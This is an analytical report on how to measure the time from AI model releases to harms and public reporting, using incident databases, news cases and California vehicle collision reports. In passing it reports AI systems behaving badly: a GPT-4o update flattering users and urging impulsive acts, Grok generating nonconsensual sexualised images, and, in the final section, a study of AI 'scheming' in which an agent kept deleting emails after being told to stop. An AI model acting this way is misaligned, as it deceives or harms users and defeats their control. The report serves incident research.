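No published study appears to match individual incidents with the model versions involved. The closest work matches incidents only with companies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) connects 320 AIID incidents with 47 AI vendors to compare the incidents with the vendors' policies on reporting security flaws. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise matched their incidents with companies' filings. Neither dataset could show whether a company's newest model failed sooner after release than the one before it.

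A study of that question would first need the model version involved in each incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that incident reports include the exact model and system version, and that developers keep a change log for each new version. Investigators could then check whether a recent update introduced the fault. If they had access to that version, they could try to reproduce the incident and run the same prompts on the previous version. A fault that appeared only in the new version would be much stronger evidence that the update introduced it than a release date close to the incident date.

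The second requirement is usage data, broken down by version and by week or month. Annual totals for a whole company are too coarse, because users can move to a new model within days. For many harms, the denominator should be the number of relevant conversations rather than all conversations, such as conversations about self-harm for a study of self-harm, or medical questions for a study of unsafe medical advice.

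It would also need comparison models that people were using at the same time. Suppose an old model had two reported incidents per million conversations before a new one came out. In the month after the release, the new model has six per million and the old one has five. Comparing the new model with the old one's earlier rate would suggest that risk had tripled. But the old model's rate also rose, although the model hadn't changed, so most of the increase probably came from press attention or some other outside event. The new model might account for the remaining one incident per million.

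This comparison works only if the two models have similar users. If teenagers switch to the new model first and companies stay with the old one, the difference could come from the users rather than the models. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing the same kind of conversation on both models or, better, by using a gradual rollout in which the company randomly chooses who gets the new model first.

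Researchers should choose the matching rule before they look at the results. It should specify which releases count, which date to use for an incident, how long after a release to look for incidents, and what to do when the version is unknown. For example, switching from start dates to record dates reclassified some of Allmendinger and colleagues' incidents. Researchers could then apply the same rule to dates without a release, to see how often it shows an effect where there should be none.

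Even a well-designed study may not find enough incidents. With a release every 20 days, 35% of incidents would fall in the first week after a release by chance alone. If the true share were 50%, a study would need about 80 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each incident would need a known start date and model version. The AIID had six individual cases involving chatbots and self-harm for 2025.

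## Cases with known dates, after a release and after a public event

A few incidents have enough known dates to trace each one from release to publicity. In the six below, the time from the harm to the first public mention of an AI system's role in it ranges from about three days to more than eight months.

| Case | Release | Harm | AI's part becomes public | Database date | Harm to publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
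| GPT-4o update makes ChatGPT flatter its users | 24 April 2025 | From 24 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | None in AIID Incidents 1008–1084 | About 3 days |
| Grok undresses people in photographs on X | By 24 December 2025 (edit button) | By 28 December 2025 | By 2 January 2026 | AIID: 25 December; AIM: first on 2 January | About 5 days |
| School shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada | ChatGPT version unknown | 10 February 2026 | By 30 April 2026 | AIID: 10 February 2026 | 79 days at most |
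| Suicide of a man in Colorado | May 2024 (GPT-4o) | November 2025 | January 2026 | AIID: November 2025 | 1 to 3 months |
| Suicide of Adam Raine, aged 16 | May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 11 April 2025 | By 31 October 2025 | AIID: 11 April 2025 | 203 days at most |
| Shooting at Florida State University | ChatGPT version unknown | 17 April 2025 | 2026 | AIID: 17 April 2025 | At least 259 days |

Several of these entries are limits rather than exact dates. For example, the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users* page dates Raine's case, Incident 1192, to the day he died. Atherton lists Incidents 1153 to 1253 as added from August to October 2025, so the case was public by the end of October and may have been public well before then.

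The six cases can't be averaged into a typical lag because they include only harms that someone discovered. The list would look the same if most harms of some kind never came to light, or took ten years to do so. It does show that lags this short and this long both occur. A developer who watched each release closely for six weeks would have been in time for the first two cases, but Raine died about 11 months after GPT-4o's release, and the man in Colorado died about 18 months after it.

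### Three days: the GPT-4o update

OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff monitored feedback for two days, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version.

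The public found out just as quickly. VentureBeat (2025) quotes a post from that Sunday night in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the personality had become too sycophantic. ChatGPT conversations are private, but the change reached many people in the same weekend. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly users at 500 million. Regular users could compare the chatbot's tone with that of the week before and notice the difference without seeing anyone else's logs.

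The three-day lag is approximate. Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", so an earlier update may have started the problem. OpenAI also dates the update to 25 April in one place but describes a rollout from 24 to 25 April in another, and that one-day difference is a third of the lag.

Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not specifically flag sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small group of trial users also seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI decided to launch. The lag from release to discovery was about three days, but the testers' warning and the trial users' first use of the new version both came before the release.

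The update's date is public only because the update went badly and OpenAI published a detailed timeline after the outcry. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, did not proactively announce it, and said too little about it in the release notes. If an equally quiet update had harmed a few people without causing an outcry, outsiders would probably have no release date to measure a lag from.

Even this case may be missing from a study based on the AIID. Atherton lists Incidents 1008 to 1084 among the additions of April and May 2025, and none of them covers the update, possibly because OpenAI's account describes risks to users in general and doesn't identify anyone who was harmed.

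### Grok: outputs that anyone could see

In December 2025, X gave users a button to edit any picture on the platform with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reproduces a user's complaint about the feature from 24 December, a day before Musk announced it. The user warned that people could now edit someone's family photographs. This user had identified what the OECD calls a hazard, possibly on the first day the feature was available.

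The harm followed within days. Zeale quotes a post in which Grok dated one sexualised image of children to 28 December. A chatbot's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, but the abuse had clearly begun by 31 December. Indicator cites an estimate by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, of about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute that day. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors* (2026), the first AIM record of the episode, has about 30 articles, all from 2 January.

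Discovery was quick because Grok published the images itself. Users replied to a woman's photograph with a request to undress her, and Grok's account posted the result in the same thread. Victims could see the image and the name of the system that made it.

Outsiders could also measure the harm. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from a company that collects posts on X to estimate that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days were sexualised images of women. X later restricted what the Grok account would post. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private and nobody could count them by collecting posts.

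The timing also depended on publicity. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days. The articles of 2 January came nine days after the first complaint about the button but only two days after Musk's post. With fewer users, the same fault might have taken longer to reach the press.

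The button may not be the right release to count from. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, links the wave of complaints to the button's introduction, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1329* describes requests that users typed as replies instead of using the button. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* cites a May 2025 investigative report that found Grok answering requests like "remove her clothes" and publishing the results. The harm began four days after the button appeared, but the press had known of this kind of failure for about seven months. The button probably made an old fault easier to exploit, and Musk's post drew attention to it.

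The two databases would give very different lags for this episode. The AIID has one incident, dated 25 December, the day of Musk's announcement. The 29 reports under that incident include news from 28 July 2026, 215 days later, about a British lawmaker's lawsuit against xAI. AIM has at least seven records, dated 2, 3, 5, 8, 21 and 23 January and 10 February. These dates are 9 to 48 days after the first complaint about the button, with a median of 15 days. An analyst who treated the records as separate incidents would count seven failures over almost six weeks.

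The later dates mostly reflect new findings and official reactions. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), dated 23 January, covers images from 29 December to 9 January. The last of the seven, the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals* (2026), includes institutions leaving the platform.

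### Months: harms that follow private conversations

When someone dies after months of private conversation with a chatbot, the person who knew most about the conversation can no longer report it. Relatives have to find the chat logs or get them from the company, then decide whether to make them public, which many do through a lawsuit. In the Colorado case, according to Atherton, the January 2026 lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced and romanticised the man's suicidal thoughts before his death in November. The table measures the lag from the death, but the alleged harm includes the earlier conversations, so the true lag may be longer.

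In the Florida State University case, the harm was public long before its possible connection with AI. The shooting killed two people on 17 April 2025 and was known about immediately. According to the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT* page, victims' families and lawyers alleged in 2026 that the accused man had used ChatGPT to discuss mass shootings, firearms and activity on the campus. OpenAI denied responsibility. Reporters covering the shooting in April 2025 could not see the accused man's conversations and may have had no reason to ask about them.

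The timing of lawsuits can lead an analyst to the wrong model version. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) refers to eight lawsuits that blame GPT-4o's "overly affirming responses" for suicides and mental health crises. The April 2025 update can't have caused Raine's death or the shooting in Florida, even though the quoted phrase sounds like a description of it. Raine died 13 days before OpenAI began to release the update, and the shooting happened a week before it.

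GPT-4o's original release is also a poor starting point, because OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year in ChatGPT. Raine's conversations may have involved more than one version, and the 11 months between May 2024 and his death are only an upper limit on the age of the version he was using when he died.

AIM lists the eight lawsuits under 13 February 2026, when OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o. The lag from release to that date is 21 months, almost the whole time the model was available. The date reflects the news of the retirement, and the summary gives no date for any of the deaths.

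Cases that surface through lawsuits can become public quickly. The Colorado case did so within three months, perhaps because families and lawyers had learned from earlier lawsuits to look for chat logs. If so, lags for new cases of this kind should be getting shorter. But right truncation would also make recent lags look shorter, because Atherton's list ends in April 2026. The list also includes the case of a Californian teenager who died of an overdose on 31 May 2025, after allegedly asking ChatGPT for guidance on drug use. That case took between 8 and 11 months to enter the database.

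Litigation also matters less for discovery when the outputs are public. In January 2026, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over Grok's images of her. Newspapers had already covered the images, and the lawsuit added detail. When the conversations are private, journalists may first learn of the case from the lawsuit.

### When the company knows first

The company that runs a chatbot holds the logs, so it can learn of a danger long before the public does. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's systems reportedly flagged conversations in which the person later suspected of the attack described gun violence. Staff reviewed the conversations and banned the account, but did not alert the police because they saw no credible, imminent threat. OpenAI reportedly contacted the police after the attack.

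The six dates are out of order in this case because someone at OpenAI had seen the conversations before the harm began, when there was only a hazard to discover. The AIID's date, 10 February 2026, is correct for the shooting but does not show how much earlier the company had relevant information. For a developer, the more useful interval is from the first flag to the decision about what to do. An outsider can calculate it only if the company publishes both dates.

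The public learned of ChatGPT's possible connection with this shooting within 79 days, compared with at least 259 days for the one in Florida. OpenAI's contact with the police may explain some of the difference. Journalists and investigators had also become more likely to ask about chatbots by 2026. Two cases are not enough to separate these explanations. In the Florida case, it is also disputed whether OpenAI should have flagged the conversations.

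Other organisations can have reasons to keep an AI system's role private. The US military used Anthropic's Claude in its raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026, when it captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. People under the bombardment could hardly have known that the military had used a language model. The OECD's *US Military Used Anthropic's Claude AI in Venezuela Raid Targeting Maduro* (2026) is dated 14 February, 42 days after the raid.

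AIM's machine-written summary of that record puts the raid in January 2024. A researcher who took the start date from the summary would find a lag of more than two years instead of six weeks. A reader would probably notice this mistake because the raid was among the most heavily reported events of the year, but the same error about an obscure chatbot case would be much harder to catch.

### Failures that need an event

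The raid also exposed a different kind of failure within hours. Helicopters flew over Caracas at about 2 am local time (1 am Eastern Time). The WIRED article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Donald Trump announced Maduro's capture a few hours later. Fortune's website carried an Associated Press story about it by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026), timed at 8:35 am.

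A little before 9 am, WIRED's journalists asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity about the US invasion of Venezuela. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces ChatGPT's reply, which began "That didn't happen" and stated that Maduro was still free. Perplexity's answer was also wrong.

ChatGPT could not have wrongly denied the capture before it took place, however long the model had been available. For a failure like this, the count should start with whichever came later, the release or the event:

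**lag = date of the failure − the later of the release date and the event date**

The choice of starting point changes the result from years or months to hours:

| Counting from | Time until ChatGPT's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch, 30 November 2022 | 1,130 days |
| The first release of GPT-5, August 2025 | Almost 5 months |
| The raid, about 1 am Eastern Time on 3 January 2026 | Just under 8 hours |
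| The Associated Press story, 8:35 am | Less than half an hour |

WIRED used the free default version of each chatbot. If ChatGPT's default was still the original GPT-5, the lag since release was almost five months. If OpenAI had replaced it in December, the lag was a few weeks. Either way, the lag since the raid was just under eight hours, provided the version was in use before the raid began. The rule is therefore especially useful when nobody knows the exact version.

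If a model is released after the event, the lag should be counted from the release date. Suppose a company launched a chatbot on 1 February 2026, and two days later the chatbot denied that the US had captured Maduro. The lag would be two days. Counting from the raid on 3 January would give 31 days, but the chatbot was not available for most of that time.

The rule also makes comparisons between models fairer. Suppose that one chatbot is a year old on the morning of the raid, another is a week old, and both answer a question about it incorrectly at 9 am. If we measure from release, the newer one seems to have failed about 50 times as fast, even though both failed equally soon after the raid. If the newer chatbot had come out during a quiet month, it might have seemed reliable for much longer.

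### Choosing the moment of the event

The event also needs a careful definition. A chatbot that denied the capture at 1:05 am had no public information to draw on. For questions about news, it is fairer to measure the lag from when reliable information became available. Trump's post appeared a few hours after the raid, and news agencies had the story by 8:35 am at the latest, so the lag could be several hours or less than one, depending on the starting point.

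WIRED's journalists chose when to test ChatGPT, so none of these figures measures how quickly it began to fail. It might have given the same answer at 6 am if someone had asked, and if the journalists had waited until noon, the lag since the raid would have been 11 hours. The reporting lag is also hard to interpret, because the person who triggers the failure in a test like this is looking for it and notices it at once.

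It is also unclear whether the wrong answer counts as an incident. WIRED tested a live product, but its article does not describe anyone who suffered from the answer. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a record connected with the capture, Incident 1333, also dated 3 January. According to the AIID's *Nicolás Maduro* page, it covers AI-generated images and videos that spread on X. An analyst who searched for the event could mistake this record for one about the chatbots' answers because the date matches.

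### A new event can reveal an old fault

A particular wrong answer becomes possible only once the event happens, but the weakness behind it may be much older. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) notes that chatbots can in theory look up recent news but may not be optimised to do so. If ChatGPT failed to search for news that morning, a tester could probably have found the same weakness months earlier by asking about another breaking story.

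The lag since the event measures how quickly someone found this particular error, while the lag since release measures how long the model may have been in use with the general weakness before that error exposed it. A developer asking whether better tests could have caught the fault needs the lag since release.

A similar case followed the Air India crash of 12 June 2025. Atherton lists an incident of the same date in which Google's AI Overview, a summary at the top of its search results, reportedly named Airbus instead of Boeing as the aircraft's manufacturer. The lag since the crash is less than a day. As with the photograph from Minab, testers could not have tried this question in advance, but they could have tried similar ones about earlier crashes.

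Other failures may be prompted by a public event but don't depend on it. In July 2025, after floods in central Texas, Grok reportedly posted antisemitic messages praising Hitler. It could have posted such messages without the floods, so the lag should be measured from the release or update that introduced the fault. Measuring from the floods would make an existing fault look like a rapid response to new circumstances.

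The case of Renée Good shows how much the measured lag can depend on the start date. An agent of the US immigration agency ICE shot and killed her in Minneapolis on the morning of 7 January 2026, and that same day Grok complied with a request to show her in a bikini. The AIID dates its separate record of this case, Incident 1385, to 7 January. The lag is 14 days from the first complaint about the edit button and hours from her death. But Grok had been undressing women in photographs since at least May 2025. Her death made her a target, and the fault that the user exploited was already well known. The event date is right for studying how quickly people target the victims of a news event, but misleading for studying how soon Grok's safeguards failed.

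An analyst can apply the rule consistently by asking whether the same kind of request could have produced the same kind of failure the day before the event. Grok could clearly have produced the same kind of images. A model could not have wrongly denied Maduro's capture before it happened, but the weakness behind that error was probably already present. Recording both the release date and the event date would let later researchers choose the interval that fits their question.

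Developers can also test for this kind of failure without waiting for journalists. An election has a known date, so they can prepare questions in advance and put them to a chatbot every few minutes once officials declare the result. That would show when the chatbot first answers correctly and whether it later gives wrong answers again. Developers can't predict a raid or a plane crash, but asking daily questions about that morning's headlines would catch the same failure.

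## Press coverage compared with compulsory reports

An incident database built from news lists incidents when the press covers them. On 9 November 2026, the OECD's monitor listed four cases in which South Korean pupils had used AI-enabled smart glasses to cheat in exams. According to the monitor's summary, the cases came to light in 2023. South Korea holds its university entrance exam every November, which may be why the story ran that week.

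The OECD acknowledges that AIM's news sources probably reveal only a subset of all incidents and hazards. Compulsory reports help check which incidents the press covers and when, because companies have to file them whether or not a journalist is interested. The most detailed comparison covers self-driving vehicles in California, where the press-based record hardly resembles the compulsory one.

### Rising counts, but not a rising share

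AIM's monthly count of incidents reached 435 at the start of 2026 and averaged more than 300 over recent months, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). However, incidents have not taken up a larger share of AI news. In a conference talk that January, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was growing but their share of all AI-related events had stayed stable. By November, it described the share on AIM's website as having gone down.

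Measuring incident stories as a share of all AI stories corrects for changes in how much a newspaper covers AI. A newspaper that hires three more AI reporters will publish more AI stories of every kind, so its count of incidents will rise even if AI systems fail no more often. But the share is a poor guide to what happens after a release, because the added reviews, interviews and stories about stock prices lower it even if the number of incident stories stays the same.

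Suppose newspapers usually publish 1,000 AI stories a day, 20 of which describe incidents. A major launch adds 500 stories. If the number of incident stories stays at 20, their share drops from 2% to 1.3% just as people start using the new model. If the extra attention leads reporters to cover ten failures they would otherwise have ignored, the count rises from 20 to 30 while the share stays at 2%. Either could happen even if the new model is exactly as safe as the old one.

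The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) breaks the total down into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds three patterns in the themes' share of coverage: increasing, intermittent and declining. A theme's share can decline even when its number of incidents doesn't. For example, 30 incidents a month make up 10% of a monthly total of 300 but 7% of a total of 435.

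Intermittent coverage causes the most trouble when measuring lags. If a type of harm happens every week, but newspapers cover it only in January and July, perhaps because of a trial or a new law, and then report everything since the last round of coverage, the harms would be reported three months late on average. A chart by record date would show two clusters a year. A model released in December would seem to fail within weeks, while an identical one released in February would seem to be safe for five months.

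### Articles cluster more than incidents do

The AIID's vehicle incidents allow a rough test of whether failures cluster around public events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared incidents in the six months before and after each of 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations, company decisions and launches. The researchers expected nine of the events to raise the level of incidents, but it rose after only three and fell after four. They expected the other eight to lower it, but it rose after four of those. None of the changes was statistically significant.

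Six months is a long window for this purpose. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the company suspended testing within nine days. The six months after the crash therefore include both the outcry and the suspension, and the level of incidents was lower than before the crash.

The spread of the monthly counts is more informative. If incidents happened independently and at a steady rate, the variance of the monthly counts would equal their mean. Vehicle incidents come close to this when counted by incident date, with a mean of 0.62 a month and a variance of 0.75 (a ratio of 1.2). The paper also gives ratios of 12 to 14, apparently for counts by report date.

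Most of the clustering is therefore in the coverage. A crash that draws 30 articles in a week adds 30 to a chart of articles but only one to a chart of incidents. A plot of AIID reports by publication date will show clusters around famous accidents even if the accidents occur almost at random.

### A blog post that became a "study"

People who run a database can also prompt press coverage themselves. In 2026, Atherton wrote in an AIID blog post that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian published an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* treats this as a warning about how much authority an informal post can acquire. One of its co-authors, AIID founder Sean McGregor, also counts the article among the database's achievements. McGregor (2026)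 writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the Guardian relied on the AIID's analysis.

The post collected records from three months, so an AIM record based on the Guardian article would have had a misleading date, like the record of NewsGuard's audit. An analyst trying to explain a sudden rise in recorded deepfake fraud that week might look for a newly released face-swapping program, when a blog post about earlier cases had caused the rise.

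### Why companies stay silent

Companies could supply the dates that journalists lack, since they have the logs and employ the engineers. McGregor explains that they rarely do because someone suing for damages has to show a harm, and a company that keeps a written record of harms may have to hand it over in court. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. McGregor sees the lawsuits against AI companies as part of the same trend. Instead of recording harms as such, many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes.

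Litigation reveals private chat logs, as in the ChatGPT cases, but it also discourages companies from recording when they first noticed a problem. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That might make products safer, but outsiders would still not learn when companies discovered the problems.

Official responses to published incidents are also rare. Since 2023, AIID editors have marked reports in which a developer or deployer publicly acknowledges an incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found such a response for only 5.8% of the incidents added since then. Their March 2025 copy of the database had 962 incidents, 48 of them with a response. Even when responsibility was clear because a large technology company had both built and deployed the system, incidents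 often had few formal responses or none.

Even a legal duty to disclose risks produces few reports of incidents. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

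What the filings mention depends on who is harmed. They covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed no matching type of risk before or after changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Its filings did cover the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini told a student to die. But a general warning that chatbots may produce harmful content doesn't show when any particular failure happened, and a company can repeat it for years without mentioning an incident.

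### Vehicle incidents and collision reports in California

California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with the AIID's vehicle incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The DMV data contain 793 collision reports, around ten a month with a peak of 22, while the AIID has between zero and four incidents a month.

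If journalists covered a steady share of collisions, the two series should rise and fall together. They hardly do:

| Comparison | Result | Perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the same month | 0.123 | 1 |
| Highest correlation, with the AIID two months behind | 0.199 | 1 |
| Agreement on phases beyond chance (κ) | 0.062 | 1 |
| DMV changepoints also found in the AIID | 2 | 5 |

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. An r of 0.123 corresponds to about 1.5%, so the number of AIID incidents in a month is a very poor predictor of the number of collisions.

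Some of this weakness comes from the small counts. Suppose that the DMV receives ten reports in an average month, with a standard deviation of five, and that journalists cover 8% of collisions, chosen at random. They would cover 0.8 collisions a month, close to the AIID's actual rate in recent years. The correlation would still be only about 0.42, because even a month with 15 collisions could pass without a story. The observed correlation is well below that. Allowing for chance, the true correlation could be as high as about a third, which is still lower than the 0.42 in this example.

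The researchers also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction, in case press reports were late. The highest of the 13 correlations was 0.199, with the AIID two months behind the DMV, and it was not statistically significant. Late reporting is therefore not a good explanation for the mismatch.

Even a clear peak at two months would be hard to interpret as a press delay. The AIID series counts incidents by the date they occurred, so an article published two months after a crash should not move the crash to a later month. A real shift would suggest that editors had often entered the date of the news instead. A two-month shift also measures something different from the 170-day mean delay for vehicle reports, which compares the date of each article with the date of the incident it describes.

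### Phases and changepoints

The researchers next assigned each month to one of six phases, according to the number of incidents and the trend over three months. The phases range from "No Evidenced Occurrence" through rapid expansion to rare and mitigated harm. The AIID and the DMV had the same phase in 15.3% of months. The researchers calculated that chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two series achieved:

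**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062**

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a κ of 1 means every month matches. The κ here is 0.062, so the phases based on press reports are nearly useless for predicting the phases based on compulsory reports.

However, the method made much of this disagreement unavoidable. The AIID had no vehicle incidents in 46 months, and the method classified all of them as "No Evidenced Occurrence". The DMV series never had that phase because, according to the researchers, there was at least one collision every month. Those 46 months therefore could not match. Of the other 39 months, 13 matched, compared with about eight expected by chance. Even if all 39 had matched, κ would have been only about 0.40.

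These totals add up to 85 months, but January 2019 through February 2025 is only 74 months. If the extra 11 months come after the AIID series ends and are counted as months without incidents, they would make the agreement look worse than it is.

For changepoints, the researchers ran the PELT algorithm on both series with the same penalty for extra breaks:

| Changepoint | AIID | DMV |
|---|---|---|
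| April 2020 | No | Yes |
| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | No | Yes |
| October 2022 | Yes | No |
| August 2023 | No | Yes |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

Two of the DMV's five changepoints fall in the same months as changepoints in the AIID, but this could be a coincidence. The six distinct dates across both datasets fall 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 and 70 months after January 2019. These are all multiples of five, so the algorithm seems to have tested only every fifth month as a possible break, which leaves 14 dates to choose from. If three AIID changepoints and five DMV changepoints fell on those dates at random, at least two would coincide about 27% of the time.

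The five-month steps also limit how the dates can be used. A break dated August 2023 could have happened in June or October. Because companies were updating their vehicles' software during that period, an analyst could not tell which release came just before the break.

### When Cruise stopped driving

In October 2023, Cruise suspended operations after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. Its collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. PELT, run on Cruise's reports alone, found a break within three months of the suspension. The August 2023 break in the full DMV series probably reflects the same event, given the coarse dates.

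The AIID series has no break at that time. Its level was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, a small rise that was not statistically significant. If the standard deviation is that of the monthly incident counts, the rise amounts to about two extra incidents over half a year.

The researchers attribute the rise to a surge in media coverage. More articles about the dragging could not have caused the rise, because the AIID groups them under a single incident. Reporters or editors would have had to find other incidents. The AIID series also includes other companies' vehicles, which were still on the road, so it could rise while Cruise's own collisions fell.

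The suspension is still a useful test because it took a fleet off the road on a known date, just as a release puts one on. The fleet had several reported collisions a month before it stopped driving, but the press-based series showed no drop afterward. The launch of a fleet of the same size might be just as hard to see in the AIID, so an analyst who found no increase in incidents after such a launch could not conclude that the new vehicles were safe.

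### Different places and different events

The AIID and the DMV record different things, which weakens the comparison. The AIID accepts incidents from anywhere and includes those involving Teslas whose drivers were supposed to be supervising them. Those incidents, like the Waze and Tesla marketing cases, don't belong in a list of collisions by autonomous test vehicles in California. The DMV receives reports of minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, but a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it may harm a patient without leading to a collision report.

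Some of the mismatch would therefore remain even if journalists covered every serious accident on the day it happened. The researchers call the DMV data the "closest available approximation" of the truth, which is fair for collisions in California but less so for the full range of vehicle incidents in the AIID.

Matching individual cases would be a better test than the correlation, which combines reporting lag, missed collisions and selective coverage in one number. For each AIID incident that involved a collision in California, a researcher would find the corresponding DMV report and subtract the date of the collision from the date of the first article to get the reporting lag. The share of DMV reports without a matching incident would show how much the press misses, and comparing matched with unmatched reports would show whether injuries, famous companies or videos attract coverage.

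The paper also uses a different approach, in which experts read the AIID records and apply their knowledge of the industry. The researchers excluded Teslas, concentrated on California and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 and the accident of October 2023. They report that these events capture two of the most important changes in the collision data.

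This reading produced a more sensible history than the statistics did, but it was not a blind test because the researchers already knew that history. It also can't be used to measure how soon a new system fails. The researchers took early incidents as signs that a company had started to deploy its vehicles, and dating a deployment this way gives a release-to-harm time of zero. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had in fact been testing on public roads in California since 2009.

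### What compulsory reports leave out

Compulsory reports don't depend on a journalist choosing to cover an incident, but someone still has to notice the harm. Suppose a law gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it. A company that learns of a harm after 200 days and reports it 14 days later has met the deadline, but the lag is 214 days.

Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. A harm could therefore be reported promptly to the authorities and still have no date in the press-based databases. McGregor adds that the reporting rules in the EU and California cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that the infrastructure to collect and share such data on a large scale does not yet exist. He suggests that governments start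 with security incidents, for which reporting systems are well established and companies resist less.

Records that include both the date a product entered the market and the date it failed would be more useful for the question of release timing. Medical devices come close, because a regulator authorises a device on one date and may record a recall on another. But the time between those dates is not the release-to-harm time, as an invented AI-based heart monitor shows:

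| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | The regulator authorises the monitor |
| 1 June 2024 | Hospitals start using it |
| 1 September 2024 | A wrong reading first harms a patient |
| 1 December 2024 | A hospital connects the harm with the monitor |
| 1 February 2025 | The manufacturer recalls it |

The monitor was recalled 337 days after its authorisation. Nobody used it for the first three months, it harmed someone after 92 days of use, and the recall came five months after the harm.

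Other recalls happen before a fault has hurt anyone, so there is no time from release to harm to measure. As with AI models, an analyst would also need data on devices that were never recalled, and would have to compare devices of the same age.

### Collecting failures from social media

Users can post about a failure long before a journalist or regulator takes it up. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such posts from X to look for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or users did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. They argue that incident databases are too slow for emergencies because reports can take days, weeks or months to be added. Even the 2 to 15 days that the EU's AI Act allows for reporting serious incidents may be too long when officials need to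 act within hours.

The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI together with signs of scheming or a strong reaction, and that contained an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. This produced about 3.4 million posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A language model discarded most of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9. They kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents. The AIID added 109 records of all kinds from February to April 2026.

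The number of incidents also grew much faster than general complaints about AI:

| | First month | Final month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Separate incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

More scheming could explain the difference, as could more people using AI agents that can delete files or send emails. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also allow that users may have become better at posting good evidence. Using X instead of newspapers therefore doesn't separate changes in failures from changes in use and attention.

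Social media can shorten the time between publication and collection. A program can find a post within minutes, without waiting for a reporter to write a story or an editor to add it to a database. Some users also notice a failure at once and can post a screenshot the same day. In one incident, a user repeatedly told an AI agent to stop while it deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

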